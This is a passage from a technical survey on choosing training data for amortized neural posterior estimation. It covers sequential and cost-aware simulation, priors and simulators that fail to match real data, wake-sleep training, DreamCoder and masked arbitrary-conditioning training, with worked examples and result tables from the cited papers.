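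In each round, Griesemer and colleagues drew between 256 and 512 candidates from the proposal, scored them with 100 versions of the network, and simulated the top 32. Selection changes the distribution of simulated parameters again, so a correction based only on p̃ would be wrong. Greenberg and colleagues' multiple-choice loss allows for this because it compares the parameter values in a list with one another, provided that a fixed share of the lists still covers the whole posterior.

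The main test used a traffic simulator of the Munich region, with 5,329 unknown travel demands and 507 traffic detectors. Each method had 128 simulations. Every starting estimate of demand was too low. For each starting estimate, the table averages the reported errors over four settings.

| Method | Error, start about 40 percent too low | Error, start about 25 percent too low but noisier |
|---|---|---|
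| Approximate Bayesian computation | 0.305 | 0.161 |
| PC-SPSA, a specialized traffic optimizer | 0.174 | 0.172 |
| SNPE-C | 0.217 | 0.143 |
| SNPE-C with uncertainty-based selection | 0.158 | 0.137 |

Selection reduced the error in all eight settings, but nearly two thirds of the improvement in the left column came from one setting, where the error fell from 0.314 to 0.161. In the right column, every improvement was smaller than the standard deviation across five runs. The error measures only how well simulated traffic matches the detector readings. With ten times as many unknowns as detectors, many patterns of demand could fit those readings, so a low error is weak evidence of an accurate posterior.

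Griesemer and colleagues tested the posterior on three benchmarks, with 1,024 simulations each. They trained a classifier to tell the network's samples from true posterior samples, so an accuracy of 0.5 is ideal and 1 is the worst. Selecting simulations reduced the accuracy from 0.749 to 0.725 on one task, but by only 0.002 on the other two (from 0.987 to 0.985 and from 0.773 to 0.771). The baseline was SNPE-C rather than sampling from the prior, so these figures isolate the effect of the acquisition function, which was small. Selection may still be worthwhile when simulations are slow, since 256 traffic simulations took about six hours and scoring candidates needs only the network.

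The score used to choose simulations depends on the goal. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) estimates a confidence set, which contains the parameter values whose p-value exceeds a threshold such as 0.05. It favours simulations at parameter values where the estimated p-value is close to the threshold relative to its standard error. If the estimate is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.02, there is a 31 percent chance that the true p-value is below 0.05, so more simulations are useful there. If the estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, the parameter value is almost certainly in the set, so more simulations there would add little.

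*Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a sequential procedure that adds generated examples to the simulated ones to get more training data from each simulation. Generating an example takes less computation than running the simulator, but any errors in the generator carry over into the training data.

### When some simulations cost more

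The methods so far count simulations, but some parameter values take much longer to simulate than others. In one epidemic model, the slowest settings cost up to ten times as much as the cheaper ones. Bharti, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware simulation-based inference*, draw parameters from

p̃(θ) ∝ p(θ) / c(θ)^k

where c(θ) is the expected cost of a simulation and k sets the strength of the penalty. They then weight each simulation's loss by c(θ)^k, as SNPE-B would.

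Suppose half of the prior's parameter values take 1 second to simulate and half take 10. With k = 1, the method draws ten 1-second values for every 10-second value and gives each 10-second value ten times the weight. The average simulation time falls by a factor of three, from 5.5 seconds to 1.8. However, the uneven weights make the sample only a third as informative as the same number of draws from the prior, so the researcher learns no more per second. With k = 1, these two effects cancel however simulation time varies with the parameters. With k = 0.5, the researcher learns 27 percent more per second in this example, and never learns less than by drawing from the prior.

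Bharti and colleagues compared their method with ordinary neural posterior estimation on three epidemic models, using 5,000 simulations each. The results below list the error, measured as a squared distance from a reference posterior trained on 50,000 simulations, and then the simulation time saved.

| Epidemic model | Prior sampling | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 0.02 | 0.02 (16%) | 0.02 (38%) | 0.23 (70%) |
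| Temporal | 0.03 | 0.06 (36%) | 0.07 (65%) | 0.07 (85%) |
| Bernoulli | 0.02 | 0.02 (23%) | 0.02 (37%) | 0.04 (47%) |

Moderate penalties cut computing time by more than a third on two of the models, with no measurable loss of accuracy. On the temporal model, even the mildest penalty doubled the error. In a radio propagation model, 10,000 simulations took 8.8 hours with k = 2 and 15.6 hours when drawn from the prior, and the posteriors looked very similar.

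Unlike SNPE, this method does not use x_o to choose simulations, so one network can still work for many observations. However, accuracy can suffer for observations whose true parameters lie in the region where simulations are slow. Bharti and colleagues reduce this risk by combining several penalties with ordinary draws from the prior, which saved 24 to 30 percent of the time on the epidemic models.

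### One observation or many

SNPE gives up much more of the benefit of amortization. Its proposals replace the prior predictive distribution with a training query distribution concentrated around x_o, so the network trains on few other observations. SNPE-B and SNPE-C still target the correct posterior for those observations, but the network has little data to learn it from.

Truncated proposals can make the training target wrong for observations other than the one used for truncation. In the example with 1,000 parameter values, a new measurement might come from one of the 980 that truncation removed. The network's output would still be limited to the remaining 20, and more training would not help.

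A researcher with several observations therefore has to repeat most of the work. If 10,000 sequential simulations gave the same accuracy on one observation as 100,000 from the prior, the sequential method would no longer save any simulations once the researcher had ten observations.

Checking calibration is also harder, because the usual test needs posteriors for many simulated datasets. Repeating the full 180,000-simulation procedure on 200 datasets for the brain cell model would take 36 million simulations. Deistler and colleagues instead test the trained network on data simulated from the truncated region. This needs far fewer simulations, but it checks coverage only on average over that region, so the posterior for x_o could still be wrong.

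### Choosing the user's data

A separate line of work chooses which real measurements to make, rather than which simulations to train a network on. *ASBI* (2025) helps a researcher tune a simulator to a real environment by choosing informative actions to take there.

*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a single system to choose measurements and infer a target from them. Each training episode begins by drawing a parameter set from the prior and an inference target from a list. The target may be, for example, a subset of the parameters or a set of predictions, and the designer sets the probability of drawing each one according to how likely or important it is. A policy then picks a measurement, the simulator returns the result, and the network updates its answer. The policy's reward is the increase in the log probability that the network gives to the target's true value. Measurements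 are random early in training because the network's answers are still too poor to provide useful rewards.

The policy also affects the training questions, because it determines which datasets the inference network sees. But it chooses each measurement based on the target and the data so far, without access to the hidden parameters. This leaves the correct posteriors unchanged, just as weights that depend only on the data do, so no correction like SNPE's is needed.

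Sampling targets during training lets users choose later which parameters to estimate. In a model of human perception, two parameters describe sensitivity to a stimulus, and two describe guessing and lapses of attention. ALINE chose stimuli near the threshold of perception when the target was sensitivity, but switched to easy stimuli at the extremes of the range when the target was guessing and lapses. Mistakes on those easy stimuli are more likely to come from guessing or inattention than from failing to perceive the stimulus. ALINE estimated the guess and lapse rates much better than QUEST+, a standard method that always targets all four parameters.

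On a task of locating hidden sources, the standard lower bound on information gained was 8.91 for ALINE's measurements, compared with 7.70 for the best competing method and 5.17 for random measurements. On an economic model, ALINE's bound was 14.37, slightly below the best competitor's 14.60. Even when it chooses measurements well, ALINE still needs suitable training questions. Huang and colleagues note that it must be retrained for a different prior and can perform worse on observations very different from those in training.

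## Broader priors and noisy simulations

ALINE's dependence on its prior and on familiar observations is typical of networks trained on simulations. Real parameters may lie where the prior gives little probability, and real measurements may contain errors that the simulator never produces. Misspecification is a mismatch between the generative model and the process behind the real data. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems it causes. The network may have to extrapolate because few or no simulations resemble the real data, and even an exact posterior can concentrate on bad parameter values. A designer can hedge by drawing parameters from a prior wider than anyone's actual beliefs, or by adding errors to the simulated data.

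### What a wider prior costs

Suppose a measurement x equals a parameter θ plus normal noise with variance 1, and the prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The posterior is also normal, with

mean = x · s²/(s² + 1) and variance = s²/(s² + 1)

For x = 2, a prior with s = 1 gives a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. Widening the prior to s = 3 gives a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.9. A network trained on the wider prior learns the second posterior.

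Whether the hedge pays off depends on where real parameters come from. These are the average squared errors of the posterior mean:

| Standard deviation of real parameters | Training prior with s = 1 | Training prior with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 0.90 |

An unnecessarily wide prior raises the error by 64 percent, but one that is too narrow nearly triples it. The network trained on the narrow prior would also output a variance of 0.5 when its squared error averaged 2.5, so its intervals would be much too short.

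The wider prior also trains the network on more extreme data. Among 30,000 simulations, fewer than one on average would have a measurement beyond ±6 with s = 1, compared with about 1,700 with s = 3. But it makes simulations sparser near zero, especially with many parameters. With ten independent parameters, raising s from 1 to 3 reduces the share of draws that have every parameter within one unit of zero from about 2 percent to about one in 700,000.

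### Breadth without the wide prior's answer

A researcher who believes s = 1 can still train broadly by making the prior an input, much as Ko and Domke did with whole models. If s varies during training and the network receives it along with x, the network learns to output 1 or 1.8, depending on s.

*PriorGuide* (Yang, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs of this kind. The Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE) takes a histogram of the prior for each parameter, while the Distribution Transformer takes a mixture of Gaussians. Another design lets the user pick from a fixed list of priors. All of them restrict users to the kinds of prior used in training, and ACE's separate histograms can't represent correlations between parameters.

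PriorGuide itself changes the prior after training. Write p_train for the training prior and q for the new one. The new posterior is

q(θ | x) ∝ p(θ | x) · q(θ) / p_train(θ)

SNPE-A makes the same kind of correction for its proposal. In the example, the wide prior's posterior has mean 1.8 and variance 0.9. Removing the old prior and adding the new one changes the precision to 1/0.9 − 1/9 + 1 = 2, so the variance is 0.5. The mean becomes (1.8/0.9)/2 = 1. Both values exactly match the posterior for s = 1.

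Few real posteriors allow such a simple calculation. PriorGuide therefore works with diffusion models. At each step of removing noise, the network supplies a direction, called the score, and PriorGuide adds a correction:

new score = original score + ∇ log E[ r(θ_0) | θ_t, x ]

Here θ_t is the current noisy value, θ_0 is the finished sample, and r is the ratio q/p_train. The correction moves θ_t towards values that are likely to end in samples that have more weight under the new prior. To compute the expectation, Yang and colleagues approximate the distribution of θ_0 by a Gaussian and the ratio by a mixture of Gaussians. Users can reduce the error from the first approximation by adding sampling steps at each noise level. *MA-SBI* (2026) estimates that each sample takes about 100 network evaluations.

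Yang and colleagues tested narrow new priors on six problems. The accuracy columns below come from the same kind of classifier test that Griesemer and colleagues used, where 0.5 is ideal. The error columns give the root mean squared distance from the true parameters.

| Problem | Accuracy, no adaptation | Accuracy, ACE | Accuracy, PriorGuide | Error, ACE | Error, PriorGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
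| Two Moons | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Radio propagation | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Linear, 10 parameters | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Linear, 20 parameters | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Multisensory perception | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

PriorGuide's samples were the hardest for a classifier to distinguish from the true posterior on all six problems, but ACE had much lower errors on the linear ones. A few of PriorGuide's samples may have landed far from the truth, which would affect squared error more than classifier accuracy. PriorGuide also did slightly worse than no adaptation on the perception model when the new prior was only mildly informative (0.88 against 0.86).

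The new prior has to lie where the training prior provided enough simulations. Going from s = 1 to s = 3 would multiply the density at θ = 6 by about 3 million, in a region where the network had almost no training data. Training on a wide prior and narrowing it later is much safer.

None of these methods can repair a faulty simulator. Suppose θ is 2 and a broken instrument adds 5, so x is 7. The narrow prior estimates θ as 3.5 and the wide one estimates it as 6.3. The wide prior does worse here because it gives the bad measurement more weight.

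### Adding errors to the simulations

To prepare for bad measurements, a designer can corrupt each simulated dataset before the network sees it. This changes the likelihood, just as a proposal changes the prior. If p(y | x) is the probability of turning clean data x into corrupted data y, the network learns the posterior under the likelihood

p(y | θ) = ∫ p(y | x) p(x | θ) dx

The form of the corruption matters. Suppose 100 measurements share an offset of 1, and each has independent noise of variance 1. With a prior of s = 1, the posterior mean is about 1 too high, but the reported standard deviation is only 0.10. Training with extra independent noise of variance 1 raises the standard deviation to just 0.14. If the designer instead adds a random offset of variance 1 to each whole dataset, the standard deviation rises to 0.71, which properly reflects the uncertainty.

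Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, tested the effect of corrupting individual measurements. They first estimated the mean of a normal distribution. Adding one value of 100 to 20 clean values centred on zero moves the exact posterior mean from 0 to 4.5, and an ordinary network produced the same error. The error therefore came from the assumed model rather than the network.

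They then trained networks on data in which each value had a 10 percent chance of coming from a t distribution around the same mean. A t distribution with fewer degrees of freedom produces extreme values more often. With one degree of freedom, it is called a Cauchy distribution.

Wu and colleagues measured robustness in two ways. A sensitivity curve shows how far a single contaminant moves the estimate as the contaminant's value varies. The breakdown point is the fraction of contaminated data at which the estimate becomes unacceptable (0 percent for an ordinary average, 50 percent for a median). A single contaminant anywhere between −100 and 100 had little effect on the Cauchy-trained network's estimate. Networks trained with three or five degrees of freedom were more sensitive to the most extreme values, probably because their training data lacked such values.

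The main test used the drift diffusion model, which explains how people make quick two-way choices: evidence accumulates at a drift rate until it reaches a boundary. Another parameter, the non-decision time, covers perception and movement. It must be shorter than the fastest response, so one accidental early key press can distort all the estimates. Wu and colleagues replaced 10 percent of simulated trials with random guesses, whose response times came from the absolute value of a t distribution or from a uniform distribution between 0 and 20 seconds.

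The ordinary network broke down with a single bad trial. The Cauchy-trained network withstood about 25 percent contamination in the affected condition, whether the bad responses took 0.01 or 20 seconds. The uniform-trained network was the most resistant to 20-second responses but the first to fail on 0.01-second ones, because a uniform distribution over 20 seconds rarely produces very short times.

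The robust network performed worse than the ordinary network on clean data. The table gives the range of accuracy and efficiency losses across the model's five parameters. Wu and colleagues calculate accuracy loss from the ratio of the ordinary network's absolute error to the robust network's, and efficiency loss from the same ratio of posterior variances.

| Contamination used in training | Accuracy lost | Efficiency lost |
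|---|---|---|
| t, 1 degree of freedom (Cauchy) | 12–24% | 27–43% |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 14–28% | 31–43% |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 14–27% | 29–43% |
| Uniform, 0–20 seconds | 6–15% | 24–36% |

For the simple normal mean, Cauchy training lost only about 0.1 percent in accuracy and 9 percent in efficiency. Some efficiency loss is unavoidable, because a network trained on contaminated data can't completely rule out contamination in a clean dataset.

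Raising the contamination rate from 1 to 20 percent increased the efficiency loss for non-decision time from 14 to 51 percent. The accuracy losses followed no clear pattern and were smallest at 20 percent, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of them. Wu and colleagues recommend a rate of 5 to 10 percent.

The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which three people judged brightness under instructions to be fast or accurate. For two participants, the ordinary network's estimates under the speed instruction changed noticeably when very short and very long responses were removed. The robust network gave consistent estimates whether or not those responses were included. Only the robust network's estimates showed the expected lower decision boundary when people were hurrying. This is encouraging, although nobody knows the true parameters.

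### Removing errors at inference time

Ward and colleagues had earlier proposed keeping the errors out of the simulator. They object that noise inside it obscures how the model is wrong, and that each new error model requires retraining. Their method, robust neural posterior estimation, trains the posterior network on clean simulations and a second network to model the distribution of simulated data. Given a real observation, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw clean datasets that could plausibly have become that observation once errors were added. It then runs the posterior network on each dataset and pools the resulting posteriors.

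The error model treats each summary statistic separately. With probability 0.5 the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, and otherwise it is Cauchy with a scale of 0.25, in units of the statistic's standard deviation. This is called a "spike and slab" model because one part is narrow and the other broad. If the data make the broad part much more probable for some statistic, the simulator probably fails to reproduce that statistic. The method performed well on artificially misspecified examples, where ordinary neural posterior estimation gave misleading and erratic posteriors, but it has to run Markov chain Monte Carlo for every new observation. *MA-SBI* also describes a related method, NNPE, which is fully amortized and adds spike-and-slab noise to the simulator's output.

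### Simulating mismatch between datasets

Clinical researchers face a more structured kind of mismatch when they supplement a small current study with data from an earlier one. The earlier patients may differ in age or severity (covariate shift), or similar patients may have had different outcomes (outcome drift). In *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, Huang, Lee and He (2026) train a network on simulated pairs of studies with varying amounts of shift and drift. The network takes summaries of the two studies as input and estimates an effect θ in the current one. They call coverage "part of the method rather than an afterthought" because the network's answer is valid only for the patterns of mismatch that the simulator can produce.

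They compared the network with three existing borrowing methods, using 100 current and 200 external patients and a true effect of 1. The entries are root mean squared errors.

| Relation between the studies | Power prior | Individual weights | Commensurate prior | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Strong covariate shift | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Strong outcome drift | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
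| Both | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Under strong outcome drift, none of the older methods' 95 percent intervals contained the true effect, while all of the network's did. When the studies agreed, however, the network's error was about twice as large as the others'. The main comparison also doesn't include an estimate from the current study alone, which drift in the external data could not bias. It therefore doesn't show whether borrowing the external data was worthwhile.

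The network's estimate on real data is much less informative. Huang and colleagues used it to estimate the risk of dementia, in log-odds, among 376 people with mild cognitive impairment. Its posterior mean of −1.60 was close to the observed −1.58, but the training prior, uniform from −3 to 0, already had a mean of −1.5. The posterior's standard deviation was 0.86, almost the same as the prior's 0.87. The observed rate alone has a standard error of about 0.14 on this scale, so the network seems to have used very little of the information in the data.

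### Errors nobody anticipated

One objection is that added noise protects only against errors the designer thought of, and the experiments partly support this. The uniform-trained network was weak against very short responses, which its training data rarely contained. Wu and colleagues accept that designers need a general idea of the likely range of contaminants. Huang and colleagues warn that their network is unreliable for mismatches outside its simulations.

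One reply is that a designer doesn't have to specify the errors precisely. Ward and colleagues used the same spike-and-slab settings on every task to show that large improvements don't require strong prior knowledge or careful tuning. However, they chose the artificial errors themselves. Networks can also generalize beyond the contaminants they were trained on. The network trained with uniform contaminants was robust to response times of 20 to 25 seconds, although its training contaminants never exceeded 20 seconds. The objection therefore seems stronger for new kinds of error, such as a shared offset, than for larger errors of a familiar kind. Designers can look for new kinds of error in real observations whose parameters are unknown, or search for the most damaging perturbations.

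Another response is to change the inference rule instead of the simulations. In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier robust amortized methods, including those of Ward and Wu, have no formal guarantees. Their method learns the likelihood from clean simulations, then replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss that gives extreme observations little weight. They prove that the result is robust to outliers. The general version still needs Markov chain Monte Carlo for each dataset, while a faster one requires Gaussian priors and a more restricted model of the data. The guarantee covers only outliers, so it would not help with an offset shared by all 100 measurements, because none would stand out.

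## Wake-sleep training on self-generated data

The methods so far keep the generative model fixed. When nobody can write a good simulator, a computer can learn one from real data while it trains the inference network. The training questions then come from a model that is still wrong, and what the network learns from them affects how the model changes next. The classic method of this kind is the wake-sleep algorithm.

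### The Helmholtz machine

In *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) trained a Helmholtz machine, a layered network of units that are each on or off. The bottom layer holds the data x, such as the pixels of an image, and the layers above hold hidden causes h. Downward connections form the generative model p_θ(x, h), and upward connections form the inference network q_φ(h | x). In both directions, the states of the units in one layer set the probability that each unit in the next turns on. Training repeats four steps.

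1. Wake: take a real observation x and sample an explanation h from the inference network.
2. Adjust the generative model to make this pair of x and h more probable.
3. Sleep: ignore the data, and sample causes and then an observation from the generative model. The result is a "fantasy".
4. Adjust the inference network to make it more likely to recover the causes that produced the fantasy.

The adjustments are simple. In step 2, the weight from unit k down to unit j changes by ε · s_k · (s_j − p_j), where s is a unit's state (0 or 1), p_j is the generative model's probability that unit j is on, and ε is a small step size. Step 4 uses the same rule in the upward direction. The two phases minimize these losses:

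L_wake(θ) = E_{x ~ data} E_{h ~ q_φ(h | x)} [ −log p_θ(x, h) ]

L_sleep(φ) = E_{(x, h) ~ p_θ} [ −log q_φ(h | x) ]

The sleep loss is that of neural posterior estimation, with the current generative model as the simulator.

Hinton and colleagues trained a separate machine for each handwritten digit, using 700 small images of that digit, then assigned each new image to the machine that could encode it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for matching each image to its nearest training example. An ordinary classifier network had an error rate of at least 5.6 percent, even with settings tuned on the test data.

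*Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?*, by Frey, Hinton and Dayan, compared wake-sleep with slower ways of fitting the same kind of generative model. On one synthetic problem, where the best possible score was about 63.5 bits per example (lower is better), wake-sleep reached 65.2 bits in 3 hours. A Markov chain method with no inference network reached 63.9 bits but took 240 hours. On digits, a simpler model with no hidden causes did better than wake-sleep, reaching 35.9 bits compared with 39.1.

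### Two different divergences

The wake loss comes from the free energy, which is the bound L from the discussion of the amortization gap with its sign reversed:

F(x) = E_{h ~ q_φ(h | x)} [ log q_φ(h | x) − log p_θ(x, h) ]

F therefore exceeds −log p_θ(x) by the reverse divergence, KL(q_φ ‖ p_θ). The wake phase lowers F by changing the generative model. Lowering F by changing the inference network would require minimizing the reverse divergence on real data. The sleep phase instead minimizes the forward divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ q_φ), on fantasies. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) points out that this changes both the direction of the divergence and the data it is averaged over. Hinton and colleagues accepted these changes because the available estimate of the correct gradient becomes noisier as the network grows.

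The direction of the divergence matters when the network can't represent the posterior. For example, an observation might have exactly one of two causes, a or b, each with posterior probability 0.5. The Helmholtz machine's inference network treats causes in the same layer as independent given the layer below. Minimizing the forward divergence gives each cause probability 0.5, so the network samples both causes a quarter of the time and neither cause another quarter. These explanations are impossible under the model, so F is infinite. Minimizing the reverse divergence would pick a alone or b alone, which omits one possible explanation but avoids the impossible ones.

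*Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023) calls this problem mode averaging and describes the up-down algorithm, a later variant that avoids it. *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models* (2018) warns that a sleep phase is not guaranteed to improve the bound, and that the independence restriction may even prevent convergence.

Hinton and colleagues expected the wake phase to limit the damage. Because F includes the mismatch between q_φ and p_θ, lowering F favours generative models whose posteriors the inference network can represent. On a toy problem with images of horizontal and vertical bars, the remaining mismatch was only 0.08 bits. *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) also reports no empirical evidence that lacking a single objective causes problems.

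*Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that similarly alternates between generating a solution and inferring the hidden variables behind it. Both steps improve the same bound. However, the procedure refines individual answers with the model's parameters fixed, so it does not replace the sleep phase for training a network.

### A common pattern that the fantasies lack

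Fantasies can also be the wrong training questions. Hinton and colleagues noted that early fantasies are distributed quite differently from the training data. In their digit experiments, all weights started at zero, so each pixel of the first fantasies was an independent coin flip, and the inference network began by training on random noise.

The fantasies usually improve as the model does, but not always. Suppose that each day either it rains, which wets the lawn and the street, or a sprinkler runs, which wets only the lawn, or neither happens. Two sensors report whether the lawn and the street are wet, and each is wrong once in 10,000 readings. All this is built into the model, which has to learn only how often each case occurs. The true frequencies are 40 percent for rain, 30 percent for the sprinkler and 30 percent for neither, but the model starts with rain and neither at about 50 percent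 each and the sprinkler at one in a million.

| Sensor readings | Real days | First fantasies | Fantasies after one wake phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn wet, street wet | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Lawn wet, street dry | 30% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Lawn dry, street dry | 30% | 50% | 45% |

There is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 fantasies include no day with only the lawn wet. The sprinkler is almost certainly never the right answer in them, so training pushes its probability towards zero for every input. On real days with only the lawn wet, the network then has to choose between rain and neither. Suppose it splits these days evenly, so that the wake phase counts half as rain and half as neither. This gives the last column. The new fantasies still lack the pattern, so the next sleep phase gives the network no training on it.

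Exact inference would let the model recover from this bad starting point, so the missing training questions are what prevented recovery. Under the initial model, the posterior probability of the sprinkler on a day when only the lawn is wet is 1 percent, because the alternative explanation, a sensor error, is also rare. Averaging exact posteriors over the real days raises the sprinkler's frequency from one in a million to 0.3 percent, and a second round raises it to 29 percent.

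### Reweighted wake-sleep

The inference network can instead be trained on real observations, but these come without their causes. *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Bornschein and Bengio, 2014) estimates the causes by importance sampling, which can also correct a network's answers after training. For each real x, it draws K candidate causes h from the inference network, weights each by p_θ(x, h) / q_φ(h | x), and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then trains the network to give more probability to the candidates with large weights. With enough draws, this approximates training on samples from the model's own posterior. The same weighted candidates are used to train the generative model. Classic wake-sleep uses a single draw to train the generative model and trains the inference network only on samples from the generative model.

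| Update to the inference network | Source of questions | Divergence minimized |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the free energy | Real data | KL(q ‖ p) |
| Sleep update | Fantasies | KL(p ‖ q) |
| Reweighted wake update | Real data | KL(p ‖ q), approximately |

Bornschein and Bengio tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The numbers below are average −log p(x) on test images, in nats, so lower is better.

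| Hidden layers of 200 units | Classic wake-sleep | Reweighted wake-sleep |
|---|---|---|
| One | 116.3 | 103.1 |
| Two | 106.9 | 93.4 |
| Three | 101.3 | 90.1 |

They also varied the inference network's training in a model with hidden layers of 10, 200 and 200 units, using five draws per image. The loss was 93.4 with sleep updates alone, 92.8 with wake updates alone and 91.9 with both. It was 171.4 when the inference network was not trained. The sleep-only and wake-only losses are close, given an uncertainty of about 0.4 on each. Most of the gain over classic wake-sleep therefore probably came from using several draws per image to train the generative model, rather than from training the inference network on real images.

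Real observations are not always the better source. Le and colleagues trained networks to infer the parse tree of a sentence under a grammar whose probabilities they were also learning. Sleep updates clearly beat wake updates here, because a handful of sampled trees rarely included one that produced the real sentence, and reweighting can't help if every candidate is wrong. A fantasy sentence always comes with a correct tree. (These results leave out about four in ten runs, which Le and colleagues dropped under a 100-hour limit, often because the network had begun sampling extremely long trees.)

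The other comparison used a line of 20 overlapping clusters, and the model had to learn only the size of each cluster. The true sizes increased steadily along the line. When the model started with sizes that fell exponentially, the samples it generated were far from the data and sleep updates did worse than wake updates. When it started with equal sizes, sleep updates did better.

### When a wrong model confirms itself

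The bad starting point in the cluster experiment also produced a lasting version of the sprinkler failure, which Le and colleagues call branch-pruning. With two draws per observation, wake-sleep settled on a model that gave zero probability to clusters 10 to 19, which contain about two thirds of the real data. The inference network was nearly perfect for this model, so the sleep loss did not reveal the problem. The wake phase never restored the missing clusters because the network never proposed them as explanations.

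In principle, the bias from training on fantasies disappears once the model matches the data. But a model can get stuck before then, and the sleep loss can't reveal this because the fantasies come from the same wrong model. A researcher could detect the failure by checking the model's probability for real observations. In the sprinkler example, days with only the lawn wet make up 30 percent of the data but have a model probability of about 0.0001. This check would not identify which explanation was missing.

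Switching to wake updates helped only partly. With two draws, the model still lost clusters 15 to 19, which made up more than a third of the data, because the candidate explanations came from the network's narrow answers. With 20 draws, wake updates recovered all the clusters, but sleep updates still did not.

Le and colleagues remedy this by drawing candidates from a mixture of the network's answer (80 percent) and a uniform distribution (20 percent). The weights account for the changed proposal, so the target is still the model's posterior. With two draws, this method still learned well and outperformed every other method they tested.

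In the sprinkler example, the uniform part gives the sprinkler a 6.7 percent chance on each draw, so five draws include it on 29 percent of the days when only the lawn is wet. After weighting, the sprinkler's average share is about 1.2 percent, close to the exact posterior of 1 percent, and the model can recover. Uniform draws work because there are only three causes, or 20 clusters, to choose from. For parse trees of unlimited size, random candidates would almost never match a sentence.

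Another remedy is to generate fantasies that are closer to the data. Bornschein and Bengio describe contrastive wake-sleep, an earlier method for deep belief networks, a related type of model. It infers the causes of a real observation, changes the top layer with a few random steps, and generates a new observation from the result. The fantasy's causes are still known, but it is more likely to resemble real data. The network therefore trains on more relevant inputs, although if the inferred causes were wrong, the fantasy may carry the same error.

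### DreamCoder's replays and fantasies

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) solves problems by writing programs, and it trains on both real and imagined questions. One task, for example, is to find a program that sorts lists, given a few example inputs and outputs. The generative model is a library of functions, which assigns a probability to every program built from them. An inference network takes a task and predicts which programs are likely to solve it.

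In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve real tasks, trying the inference network's most probable programs first. Two sleep phases follow. Abstraction finds pieces of code that recur across the solutions and adds them to the library. Dreaming trains the network on an equal mix of replays and fantasies. A replay is a real task paired with a solution from the wake phase. For a fantasy, DreamCoder samples a program from the library and runs it to create a new task, often on inputs taken from real tasks.

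Replays train the network on the actual tasks, but there are typically only 100 to 200 of these, too few to train a large network. Fantasies are unlimited, though early ones have little training value. In a drawing domain, for example, most early fantasies were simple line segments. After 20 cycles, they combined learned routines in elaborate patterns that had never appeared in the real tasks.

For each imagined task, DreamCoder searches for the most probable program that solves it and trains the network to output that program, whereas classic wake-sleep would use the program that generated the task. If the original program added 3 to a number and then subtracted 2, the target might be a program that adds 1. This helps with search, because the network does not spread its probability over many equivalent programs. But the network no longer learns a posterior. If two different programs fit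 the examples, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ideal output under this objective assigns all the probability to the first.

Ellis and colleagues compared the full DreamCoder system with versions that lacked either dreaming or abstraction. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. In drawing and tower building it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative solved more than 60 percent. One alternative trained a network only on programs from the initial library, so its simulator never improved. On text-editing problems with a ten-minute limit, DreamCoder solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards.

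Dreaming also improved the generative model. Versions with an inference network built deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, than versions without one. They also solved more tasks at the same library depth. But the ablation removed the whole dreaming phase, so it doesn't show how much replays and fantasies each contributed.

DreamCoder has a protection against self-confirmation that the Helmholtz machine lacks. For tasks with example inputs and outputs, it can run a proposed program and check the result, so a program that fails the examples never becomes a replay. However, a task that the search can't solve produces no replay and adds nothing to the library, so the network learns about it only if the fantasies happen to include something similar.

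## Choosing which variables are observed and which are asked about

One complete example, real or simulated, can supply many training questions. Suppose a record describes a day with rain, no sprinkler and wet grass. A designer can ask about the sprinkler given the grass, the grass given the rain, or all three given nothing. Arbitrary-conditioning models train on questions like these so that one network can use any subset of the variables as evidence and predict any of the others. The designer has to decide how often to use each subset as evidence.

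### Training with masks

A mask is a choice of which variables count as observed in one training example. Each training step uses a new one.

1. Draw a complete example x from a simulator or a dataset.
2. Draw a mask, which splits the variables into an observed set O and a hidden set H.
3. Give the network the values in O and the mask itself, so that it can tell a hidden variable from one whose value is zero.
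4. Score the probability that the network gives to the true value of each hidden variable.
5. Adjust the network's parameters φ slightly to improve the score.

If r is the distribution of masks, the average loss is

L(φ) = E_x E_{O ~ r} [ (1/|H|) Σ_{i in H} −log q_φ(x_i | x_O) ]

Some designers leave out the division by |H|. A mask that hides 19 variables then counts 19 times as much as a mask that hides one, so this omission also changes the weights on queries.

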